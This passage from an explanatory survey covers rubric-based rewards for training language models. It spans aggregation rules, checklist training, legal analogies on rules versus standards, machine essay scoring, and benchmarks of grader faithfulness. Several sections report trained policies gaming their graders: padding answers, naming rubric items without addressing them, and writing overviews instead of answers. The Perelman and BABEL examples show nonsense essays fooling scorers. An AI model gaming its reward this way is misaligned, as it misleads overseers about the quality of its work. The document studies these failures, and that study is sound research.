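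Implicit aggregation did best overall. Besides its gain on HealthBench, it scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than the plain rating on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers there are checked against a key, so fitting the grader's preferences can't explain that gain. Implicit aggregation did only slightly better than rating against a reference. Generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question.

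A smaller experiment shows how much the reference answers contributed. Its models trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and were tested on the same 1,000 as before.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Implicit aggregation, model-written rubrics, no reference | 32.0% |
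| Implicit aggregation, human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Implicit aggregation, model-written rubrics based on a reference | 35.9% |

The weakest rubric method, which used no reference, scored only 0.3 points higher than rating against a reference without a rubric, although Gunjal and colleagues describe it as significantly better. Using both a rubric and a reference added about four more points.

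They also varied the grader used in training:

| Grader | Implicit aggregation | Rating without a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7% | 22.0% |

The rubric helped the smallest grader most, by 4.7 points, but helped the next smallest by only 0.1, so the benefit did not change steadily with size. In a separate test, graders compared about 3,000 clinician-approved answers with versions that a model had deliberately made worse. Rubrics helped graders of every size pick the better answer, and helped the small ones most.

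### Training on checklists

A weighted score can also rank two answers instead of serving directly as a reward. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations.

To produce each checklist, four small models first answered the instruction, which gave answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then listed the ways an answer could fail, as yes/no questions with weights from 0 to 100. In early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. Every checklist therefore also includes a question, with the maximum weight, about whether the response addresses the request directly and in a suitable tone.

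The large model scored each answer on each question 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the system averaged the scores. The model also wrote a checking program for a question if it was highly confident that code could answer it exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times. The program's verdict counted as 0 or 100, and the system averaged it with the model's score. The programs were sometimes wrong. In a task to translate a greeting into Spanish, a program gave 100 to a garbled mixture of languages, while the model gave it 0.

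The policy wrote two answers to each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained the policy to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward during training.

The table compares the result with training on pairs ranked in other ways. Skywork and ArmoRM are reward models. The FollowBench column gives the share of cases where an answer met every constraint, and the AlpacaEval column gives length-corrected scores.

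| Source of the ranking | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| The same large model without checklists | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Only the checklists improved every benchmark, including IFEval, where the average rose from 77.3 to 78.6. They helped most with following detailed instructions, which is what the checklists measure. Skywork did better on the two general benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad.

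Checklists written from sample answers worked better than those written from the instruction alone, which raised the FollowBench score only to 72.8. The evidence for the programs is mixed. Removing them lowered the score from 75.3 to 73.8, but when Viswanathan and colleagues started from a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, it scored 55.3 without the programs and 51.7 with them.

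### How minor criteria outweigh a critical one

In a weighted sum, points for one criterion can make up for failing another. Suppose the rubric for the patient with strep throat and a penicillin allergy gives 5 points for not recommending penicillin, the one critical criterion, and 2 points for each of five minor criteria: advice on rest, fluids, painkillers, finishing the course and when to see a doctor. A reply that recommends azithromycin and mentions only rest scores 7/15, while a reply that recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, and includes all five pieces of advice scores 10/15.

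The minor criteria are also easier to learn. If training raises the share of replies that avoid penicillins from 60% to 70%, the average reward goes up by 0.1 × 5/15, or 0.03. If it raises the share that include each piece of minor advice from 50% to 90%, the average goes up by 0.4 × 10/15, or 0.27, and the policy only has to add a few standard sentences.

Raising the critical criterion's weight above 10 would make it outweigh all the others combined, but with 25 minor criteria the weight would need to be above 50.

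### Blocking criteria and groups

A blocking criterion sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails it. *CARE* (2026) does this by multiplication:

reward = weighted score × verdict on each blocking criterion

Each verdict is 0 or 1, so one failure cancels the credit from all the others. *CARE* uses blocking criteria to counter tricks that policies use to raise their scores, and Yu and colleagues apply a similar gate to the essential criteria in RLR³.

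Another remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The table uses the strep throat rubric again. One group contains the critical criterion, rest and fluids, with a total weight of 9, and the other contains the remaining three, with a weight of 6.

| What the reply gets right | Weighted sum | Critical criterion blocks | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
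| The five minor criteria only | 10/15 | 0 | 6/15 |
| The critical criterion and rest | 7/15 | 7/15 | 0 |
| The critical criterion, rest and fluids | 9/15 | 9/15 | 9/15 |

Grouping ranks the safe reply higher only if that reply meets every criterion in its group. The safe reply that omits fluids scores 0, while the dangerous one still scores 6/15, so the result depends heavily on which criteria share a group.

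A more flexible option is to record which criteria depend on others. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each rubric and adjusts the scores before adding them up. For example, an explanation of the dose might earn little credit if the dose itself is wrong.

### Changing only the aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests how much the aggregation matters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions whose rubrics had 20 to 30 criteria, and measured two scores on HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on criteria specific to each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score on the general consensus criteria, which were not used in training and cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

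After training with a weighted sum, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and answers became about four times as long. To the message "My baby has a fever", the model gave a 10,900-character reply that failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. Their own method, ProRubric, has a model rewrite the criteria as two to five groups. Each group has a "failure clause" that cancels the group's credit if, for example, the reply delays urgent care.

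| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |

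Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and giving one overall score recovered slightly more. Shorter answers barely helped. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria also barely helped, perhaps because they were only 13.5% of the criteria. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have carried less than 40% of the points after tripling.

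The last row complicates the researchers' conclusion that the aggregation is the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that leave out important faults. With the weighted sum still in place, adding one criterion on answering the question directly and staying in scope recovered almost as much as grouping did. The researchers object that this criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria. That makes the comparison with ProRubric unfair, but the result still shows that missing criteria matter. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness further, to 43.1, so the two explanations are compatible. That score was still well below the model's starting point.

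Edits to the untrained model's answers help explain the fall. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the key recommendation still lowered the reward by only 0.8, probably because many groups had already failed and the deletion could not reduce their scores further.

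The size of the drop also depends on the judge. The figures in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but with a judge from the same family as the training grader, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. When the judges saw no rubric, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of the pairs where it reached a clear decision, and GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, preferred them in 94% of the pairs it decided clearly.

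Outside medicine, the researchers used four general criteria for appropriateness. Training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them together recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. The wording of the criteria mattered more than the formula in science, so changing the formula alone may not be enough.

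### What strict rules cost

If every answer in a group gets zero, GRPO learns nothing from it, and strict rules make this more common. Suppose a reward is either 0 or 1, and the policy earns a 1 with probability *p*. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability that all *G* answers in a group get the same reward:

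P(no signal) = *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*

A group of eight answers has a less than 1% chance of providing no signal if each answer's probability of passing, *p*, is 0.5, but a 43% chance if *p* is 0.1. Requiring an answer to meet many criteria makes *p* small. If an answer has an 80% chance of meeting each of 25 criteria, independently of the others, it meets all of them only 0.4% of the time, and 97% of groups provide no signal.

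Bansal and colleagues measured the effect while training a model to rewrite search queries. A pass/fail reward varied within only 6.5% of groups. A graded reward, which combined search results with a rubric based on expert judgments, varied within 44% of them.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged each medical rubric into a single pass/fail group, and in about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer then got the same reward. Even so, coverage was only slightly lower, at 33.5 instead of 35.0, and appropriateness was unchanged. Scoring each ProRubric group of criteria from 0 to 3 instead of pass/fail worked about as well as the original. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging related criteria together, which doesn't require taking away all of an answer's credit for one failure.

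Blocking criteria also magnify the effect of the grader's mistakes. If a rubric has five blocking criteria and the grader wrongly fails 5% of good answers on each, independently, about 23% of good answers get a reward of zero. In a weighted sum, an answer would lose only one criterion's points for each mistake.

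## What does a precise rule leave out of a vague standard?

An aggregation rule combines only the verdicts on individual criteria, so a quality that no criterion covers never affects the reward. Lawmakers and teachers faced this problem long before AI developers did, because they also turn broad aims into exact requirements for other people to apply.

### Rules and standards

"Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a judge decides much of what a standard requires afterwards, when ruling on whether a particular driver went too fast.

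Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers have to study the problem beforehand. But they take less work to use, because drivers don't have to guess what a judge would say and judges don't have to work it out case by case. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often. If a detailed rule takes 300 hours to write and saves 15 minutes per case, it saves time overall after 1,200 cases. A training run that needs millions of verdicts far exceeds that number.

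A precise rule fits its purpose only roughly. It is overinclusive if it forbids harmless conduct, and underinclusive if it allows conduct it should prevent. A 55 mph limit penalizes a driver doing 60 on an empty, dry motorway but allows another to do 50 in thick fog. A perfectly accurate radar gun wouldn't correct either error, because both come from the rule itself.

A more detailed rule can leave out less of a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how detailed a law is from when the detail is supplied. A rule can set different speed limits for fog, rain and darkness, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. So some of the faults people attribute to rules are faults of simple rules. HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations add detail in advance, but rule writers can do this only for situations they foresee.

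### Open texture

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that nobody can foresee every case a rule will have to cover. His example was a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart used the term "open texture" for this feature of general terms, which have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones.

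Hart gave two reasons why rules have such a fringe. Lawmakers can't anticipate every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't anticipate. Whoever wrote the park rule wanted peace and quiet, but may never have weighed it against the pleasure children get from toy cars. If so, they had no exception in mind to write down. People who revise their criteria while grading are similarly deciding what they want as they encounter new cases.

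Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, objected that even seemingly clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's doubtful that a ban on vehicles should keep it out.

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested how ordinary people apply such rules. Both the wording and the purpose influenced their verdicts, but the wording mattered more. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people may also blame someone who defeats a law's purpose without violating its wording. A program that checks only the wording would probably agree with people in most ordinary cases and disagree with them more often when wording and purpose conflict.

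### Coding a speed limit

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested whether a numerical speed limit leaves as little room for doubt as it seems to. They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, along with the speed limits on the route. Each programmer worked alone for up to two weeks on a program that would find violations and issue tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013).

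The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. A third group received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

*Strict-ish liability?*, an article on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The specification reduced the variation but didn't eliminate it.

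Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once per second. The car goes 3 mph over the limit for 20 seconds, briefly drops below the limit, and then goes 3 mph over for another 20 seconds. A program that treats each reading over the limit as an offence issues 40 tickets, one that treats each stretch as an offence issues two, and one that allows up to 5 mph over the limit issues none. Lawmakers had little need to choose between these rules, because a police officer with a radar gun normally takes a reading and writes one ticket.

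Police also tend to overlook small violations, with good reason. In the data, the car went over the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. A program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to obey. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted to add a personal exemption.

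The full range of results overstates how ambiguous the speed limit is, because two of the groups had deliberately different instructions and the students had no legal training. The remaining variation among programmers with the same reviewed specification is stronger evidence of ambiguity.

### Coding a statute

Legal training doesn't remove the variation. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants on an Australian project each encoded the same four sections of the country's Copyright Act, which allow people to use protected work for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They had up to 7.5 hours and couldn't consult one another. Their coded rules were on average only 4.27% similar. A week later, they spent two hours agreeing on basic terms, then separately encoded three other sections. Average similarity rose to 57.64%.

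However, different code can express the same law. In the blog post *ICAIL 2021*, gauntlet173 objects that an earlier report of the experiment didn't separate how the participants interpreted the statute from how they encoded their interpretations. One coder might record "car in a park" as a single fact, while another records the car and its location separately, and both programs could still reach the same verdict in every case. The low similarity is therefore weak evidence of how often the programs would disagree, although the project also found real differences in interpretation. Preliminary results in Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law* also show considerable variation in how lawyers and programmers understood and encoded a statute.

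*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (Coppola, 2026) compares the results of three interpretations of Italy's electoral law when applied to the votes from the 2022 general election. The disputed step distributes parliamentary seats among 27 constituencies. Each party or coalition first gets a whole number of seats in proportion to its votes. The remaining seats go to those with the largest fractions left over, but a party that has reached its national total can't receive any more.

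The law doesn't specify the order of these operations. If officials finish one constituency before starting the next, a party may reach its total early and miss out on seats in later constituencies, so the order of the constituencies can change who is elected.

Coppola's program matched the official result for 389 of the 391 seats it covered when it followed the interpretation that officials use. Processing the constituencies one at a time in the order of the official worksheets replaced four deputies with four others, and reversing that order replaced six. A thousand random orders produced 560 different outcomes, and in 29% of them one or two seats remained that no rule in the law could fill. Coppola points out that every word of the passage is clear. People can read it without noticing that it doesn't specify an order, but a programmer has to choose one.

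Having lawyers review the code is only a partial safeguard. *Catala* (2021), which introduces a programming language for legislation, describes a test in which French lawyers read code after a two-hour course. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but five of them had missed a bug the researchers planted. The paper calls this result encouraging after so little training.

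Australia's "robodebt" system made such an error when it spread people's annual income evenly over the year, although their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. Someone who worked for six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed could seem to have had an income while claiming. The government raised hundreds of thousands of mistaken debts, which led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

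### Qualities that no list named

Teachers face a similar problem when they announce grading criteria before students write. D. Royce Sadler's *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) describes two ways such criteria conflict with a teacher's judgment.

A teacher grading with a rubric may notice an important quality that isn't on it. For example, a student writing about a historical treaty might discover that two standard accounts rely on the same forged letter, but the rubric covers only structure, use of sources and style. The teacher must then either depart from the published criteria to credit the discovery or leave the best thing about the essay out of the grade. A list of everything that could matter would be too long to use, and most of it would be irrelevant to any one essay.

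A teacher's verdicts on separate criteria sometimes don't add up to their judgment of the whole. Work may be excellent overall but only moderately good on several criteria, or do well on each criterion and still be mediocre. For example, a eulogy can be well organized, vivid and funny but still be ruined by its jokes.

A weighted sum can't represent this, because it gives humour the same value whatever else the text contains. With two criteria whose verdicts are *a* and *b*, the reward would need an extra term:

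reward = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₁₂*ab*

A negative *w*₁₂ means the two qualities together are worth less than the sum of their separate values. A rubric with 20 criteria has 190 such pairs, before counting combinations of three or more. Nobody could set all those weights by hand, but a person reading the whole text can take the important combinations into account without listing them.

Sadler argues from the practice of grading rather than from an experiment. The results from Gunjal and colleagues fit his view, since a grader that used the rubric to give one overall score did better than a weighted sum. Because that grader still had the criteria, the result supports judging them together rather than abandoning them.

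### Essays scored by machine

Automated essay scoring replaces a reader's judgment with measurable features. The psychologist Ellis Page began developing it in the 1960s. He distinguished "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a teacher cares about, from "proxes", the features that a computer can measure in their place. Fluency is a trin, and word count is a possible prox. His program combined the proxes, weighting them to predict the grades that people had given.

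Later programs measured more sophisticated features in much the same way. E-rater, from the US testing organization ETS, measures features such as grammatical errors, vocabulary and the length of an essay's parts. On ordinary essays, its scores agree with a human grader's about as well as two human graders' scores agree with each other.

Les Perelman, a former director of a writing programme at MIT, looked for essays where this agreement would fail. In 2012, *The New York Times* reported that e-rater had given its top score of 6 to a 716-word essay he had padded with more than a dozen nonsensical sentences, while a well-argued essay of 567 words got a 5. In 2014, he and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces a grammatical essay full of long words but with no coherent meaning. A commercial scoring program gave a BABEL essay on privacy 5.4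 out of 6.

The agreement on ordinary essays didn't reveal this weakness because the measurable features and the quality of the argument tend to occur together. Students who write long essays with a large vocabulary usually have something to say. BABEL produces those features without a coherent argument. A human reader would notice at once that the essay makes no sense, even if no rubric said that essays must make sense. ETS had some protection on the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate schools, because it used a human reader alongside e-rater.

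### Five kinds of loss

The experience of lawyers and teachers suggests five kinds of loss. The table gives an example of each for the patient with strep throat and a penicillin allergy.

| What is lost | What the rubric contains | Reply that it misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted qualities | Nothing about tone | A reply that recommends a suitable drug but scolds the patient for asking gets full credit. |
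| Exceptions | "Recommends a suitable antibiotic." | The patient adds that she is struggling to breathe. A reply that only tells her to call an ambulance fails. |
| Interaction between criteria | One point for suggesting azithromycin, and one for suggesting clindamycin | A reply that tells her to take both gets two points, though she needs only one of them. |
| Degree | "Warns of side effects." | One useful sentence and three pages of rare complications get the same credit. |
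| The judge's discretion | "Has at most 200 words." | A safe, clear reply of 203 words fails, though a doctor would overlook the excess. |

An author can at least partly repair the first four by adding a missing quality or exception after noticing it, scoring related criteria together, and replacing a yes/no question with a scale. But discretion is the power to depart from the written rule, so writing it down turns it into another rule. If the author allows ten words over a 200-word limit, the question of whether to make an exception arises again for a reply of 211 words.

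Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, who had also worked on the speed-limit experiment, make a similar point about the law in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015). They note that programs require people to make all contextual decisions in advance. Red-light cameras, for example, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds but can't consider why a particular driver was late. They recommend preserving human judgment at other stages of enforcement when automating one. A camera might record the violation while a person decides whether to issue a fine.

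### Judgment also fails

Human judgment is worth preserving only if people exercise it reasonably well. In 1961, Paul Diederich and two colleagues at ETS published a study in which 53 readers from several professions sorted 300 student essays into nine grades without a list of criteria. An essay's grade depended heavily on who read it. About a third of the essays received all nine grades, and every essay received at least five.

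Readers disagreed partly because they valued different things. Diederich and his colleagues found groups of readers who cared mainly about ideas, organization or grammar, for example. Written criteria can settle which of these should count, which may be one reason the experts in *InFoBench* agreed more when they used checklists. But physicians still often disagreed about HealthBench's general criteria.

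Discretion can also be unfair. In Florida, the fine for speeding rises at 10 mph over the limit, and officers often write down 9 mph to spare a driver the higher fine. Mother Jones' *New Study Says Florida Traffic Cops Are Biased* (2017) reports that 35% of white drivers got this reduction, compared with 25% of black and Hispanic drivers. Those figures alone don't prove bias, because the groups might have driven at different speeds. *High-Frequency Location Data Show That Race Affects the Likelihood of Being Stopped* (List, Brandon and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem by using location data from Lyft drivers. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely than white drivers to be stopped for speeding.

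A program with a fixed tolerance would treat drivers recorded at the same speed alike, though the cameras could still be placed unfairly. Anyone with access to the code could also see the tolerance and dispute it, whereas an officer who writes down 9 mph may never have to explain why. Hartzog and colleagues want to keep people involved, but they accept that automation can reduce bias by being consistent.

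When a baseball batter doesn't swing, the umpire must decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area above home plate that the rulebook defines by the batter's body. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Major League Baseball spent seven years automating this decision. Part of the difficulty was deciding which zone to enforce, because the zone that umpires applied had never exactly matched the rulebook. The automated system sets the top and bottom of the zone at fixed percentages of the batter's height, whereas the rulebook uses the batter's shoulders, trousers and knees.

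Since 2026, umpires have made the initial calls in regular-season games, and teams can appeal to the machine until they have lost two appeals in a game. The machine's call is final. In a survey the league conducted in 2024, 54% of players and coaches preferred this arrangement, 38% preferred umpires alone, and 8% wanted the machine to make every call. Among fans, the figures were 47%, 30% and 23%.

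## How can one tell whether a check is faithful to its criterion?

A baseball umpire and a machine that calls pitches can disagree because they apply different strike zones or because one of them misjudged where the ball went. Faithfulness concerns only misjudgments, because it takes the criterion as fixed.

Researchers test faithfulness by comparing a check's verdicts with people's, by translating the check back into plain English, or by running it on outputs whose correct verdict they already know.

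### Agreement beyond chance

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, a dataset of human grades for AI agents' work on 24 investment-banking tasks, such as valuing a company in a spreadsheet and presenting the result in slides. Two practising bankers independently marked each of the 2,464 criteria as met or unmet. A senior reviewer then settled their disagreements and corrected other mistakes.

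The bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of the criteria, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. The final labels mark 66.3% of the criteria as met. If each banker had marked that share as met without opening a file, both would have chosen "met" about 44% of the time (0.663 × 0.663) and both "unmet" about 11% of the time (0.337 × 0.337). Chance agreement is therefore about 0.55. Cohen's kappa gives credit only for agreement above that level:

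kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the bankers, this is (0.921 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or about 0.82.

The same raw agreement means much less when nearly all the verdicts are alike. If the bankers had marked 95% of the criteria as met, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and agreeing on 92.1% would give a kappa of only 0.17. HealthBench's physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked 77% as met, have a kappa of about 0.36.

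### Why accuracy can mislead

A grader that marked every banking criterion as met would be right 66.3% of the time and wouldn't catch a single fault. Dücker and colleagues therefore score graders by F1 on the unmet criteria, which combines two shares:

precision = correct "unmet" verdicts ÷ all "unmet" verdicts

recall = correct "unmet" verdicts ÷ all criteria that really are unmet

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

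A grader that always answers "met" has an F1 of zero. One that always answers "unmet" has perfect recall but only 33.7% precision, so its F1 is 0.50.

The researchers built their own grader, Gandalf, an AI agent that works on a copy of the files, runs code on them and decides what to inspect for each criterion. The table compares it with three existing graders, all using the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The personal tasks come from a separate set of 396 verdicts on agents that manage calendars, messages and bookings.

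| Grader | How it examines the work | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Model cost of grading all banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Opens the files and chooses what to inspect | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Reads a log of the agent's actions, but not the files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
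| Agent-as-a-Judge | Finds and reads files in a planned series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

Extracted text was nearly enough for the banking tasks but worked badly for the personal ones, probably because, unlike the log of actions, it often doesn't show whether an agent sent a message or made a booking. These graders differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one design choice. But RewardKit, another grader that opens the files itself, matched Gandalf with three of four models and cost less with all four, so the general approach seems to matter more than the details of Gandalf.

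Gandalf's accuracy also varied with the type of criterion. It was wrong on 4.8% of criteria that required comparing a stated figure with its source, 15.4% of those that required tracing a value between sheets or files, and 16.1% of those about visual presentation.

Even checks with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors, which matters in training. A false positive rewards work that fails the criterion, while a false negative withholds credit from work that meets it. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf made about 115 false positives and 111 false negatives each time it graded the dataset. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it made about 22 false positives and 266 false negatives. The difference between the F1 scores, 0.864 and 0.849, was not statistically significant. Dücker and colleagues didn't train a model with either version, so it is unclear which would produce the better policy.

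Comparing kappas understates the gap between Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash and a banker. Gandalf's kappa with the final labels works out at about 0.79, which seems almost as good as a banker's. But when two bankers disagree on a yes/no verdict, one of them is right, so each was wrong on average on about half of the 7.9% of criteria in dispute. A banker's error rate is therefore about 4%, less than half of Gandalf's, unless the bankers often made the same mistake.

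### Grading long reports and coding logs

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) present RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 verdicts, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on logs of coding agents. The logs are about seven times as long as the reports. Two groups of people labelled every case, agreeing on 90.4%, and the researchers then settled the disagreements. The paper reports how well people and models matched the final labels.

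The scores in the table are balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of met criteria that a grader marks "met" and the percentage of unmet criteria that it marks "unmet". A grader that always answers "met" scores 50.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
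| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

The best model matched people on the reports, and another came within about a point of people on the logs. Scores would probably be lower on a typical rubric, because Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One removed criterion required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date.

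The models tended either to pass work that met only part of a criterion or to fail work for missing something the criterion didn't require. A model can also confuse related requirements. In one condensed example, a hidden instruction told a coding agent never to reveal secret keys and never to mention the instruction itself. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule by name. The criterion was that the agent should not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions, but the grader passed the reply because the agent had kept the key secret.

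Repeating the grading and taking a majority vote helped, but most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. But different models made mostly different mistakes. Among the three strongest graders, the errors of each pair overlapped by an average of 16.1% for reports and 20.6% for logs. A panel of different models, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues used as their standard, might therefore correct more errors than repeated votes from one model.

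The results also depended on how the researchers used each grader. On a sample of the coding logs, an instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Grading four or five criteria in one call lowered every tested model's score on the logs, often by more than 10 points. A developer who changes the model, the prompt or the number of criteria per call therefore needs to measure faithfulness again.

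### Consistent verdicts can be wrong

In *Rubricon*, GPT-5 mini's repeated verdicts were highly consistent, with an average kappa of 0.943. Its kappa with experts was only 0.581 on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs from fields such as finance and physics. Most of its errors must therefore have been stable, so repeated grading would reproduce them.

Three other models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored no better with the same prompt (0.556 to 0.580). Since such different models scored almost the same, some of the disagreement may come from ambiguous criteria or the experts' own mistakes.

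The choice of human graders matters too. When people without the relevant expertise graded 367 of the criteria, their kappa with the experts was 0.281, compared with 0.455 for GPT-5 mini on the same criteria. A developer who used these people as the standard could reject a grader for agreeing more with the experts.

### When people see the grader's verdict first

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests graders for agents that use a web browser to shop, book or look things up. The paper's own grader, the Universal Verifier, writes a rubric from the task and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. It then scores the agent's work and decides whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

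On 140 recorded tasks, the Universal Verifier's agreement with people's verdicts on success had a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge and 0.31 for WebVoyager, two older graders. It passed only 1% of the failed attempts, while the older graders passed 22% and 45%. Giving the older graders the same model, GPT-5.2, reduced those rates to 7% and 10%, but they then failed about half of the successful attempts, compared with 32% for the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier's results are probably too favourable, because the researchers developed it on these 140 tasks, revising it over 32 experiments.

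On a fresh set of 106 tasks, the kappa between the grader and outside annotators was 0.58. Two annotators' kappa with each other was 0.57 at first and 0.53 later, so the researchers conclude that the grader agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. However, the 0.58 uses labels the annotators gave after reading the grader's verdict and reasons. With the labels they gave beforehand, the kappa was only 0.39. After seeing the grader's output, the annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on success, 33 of them to agree with the grader.

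Some of the changes were clearly justified. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator was inclined to trust the result because the agent had set the right filters, but the grader identified a cheaper car in the same list. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the figures can't distinguish these changes from the justified ones. A better test would have new annotators examine the disputed cases without knowing which verdict came from the grader.

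### Translating the check back

Comparing verdicts can reveal a fault only if one of the graded outputs triggers it. Another method, developed mainly for formal specifications, examines the check itself without using any outputs. A proof tool can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification expresses what the author wanted.

Suppose a program must sort a list, but its specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order, so a proof tool would certify it. The author forgot to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input.

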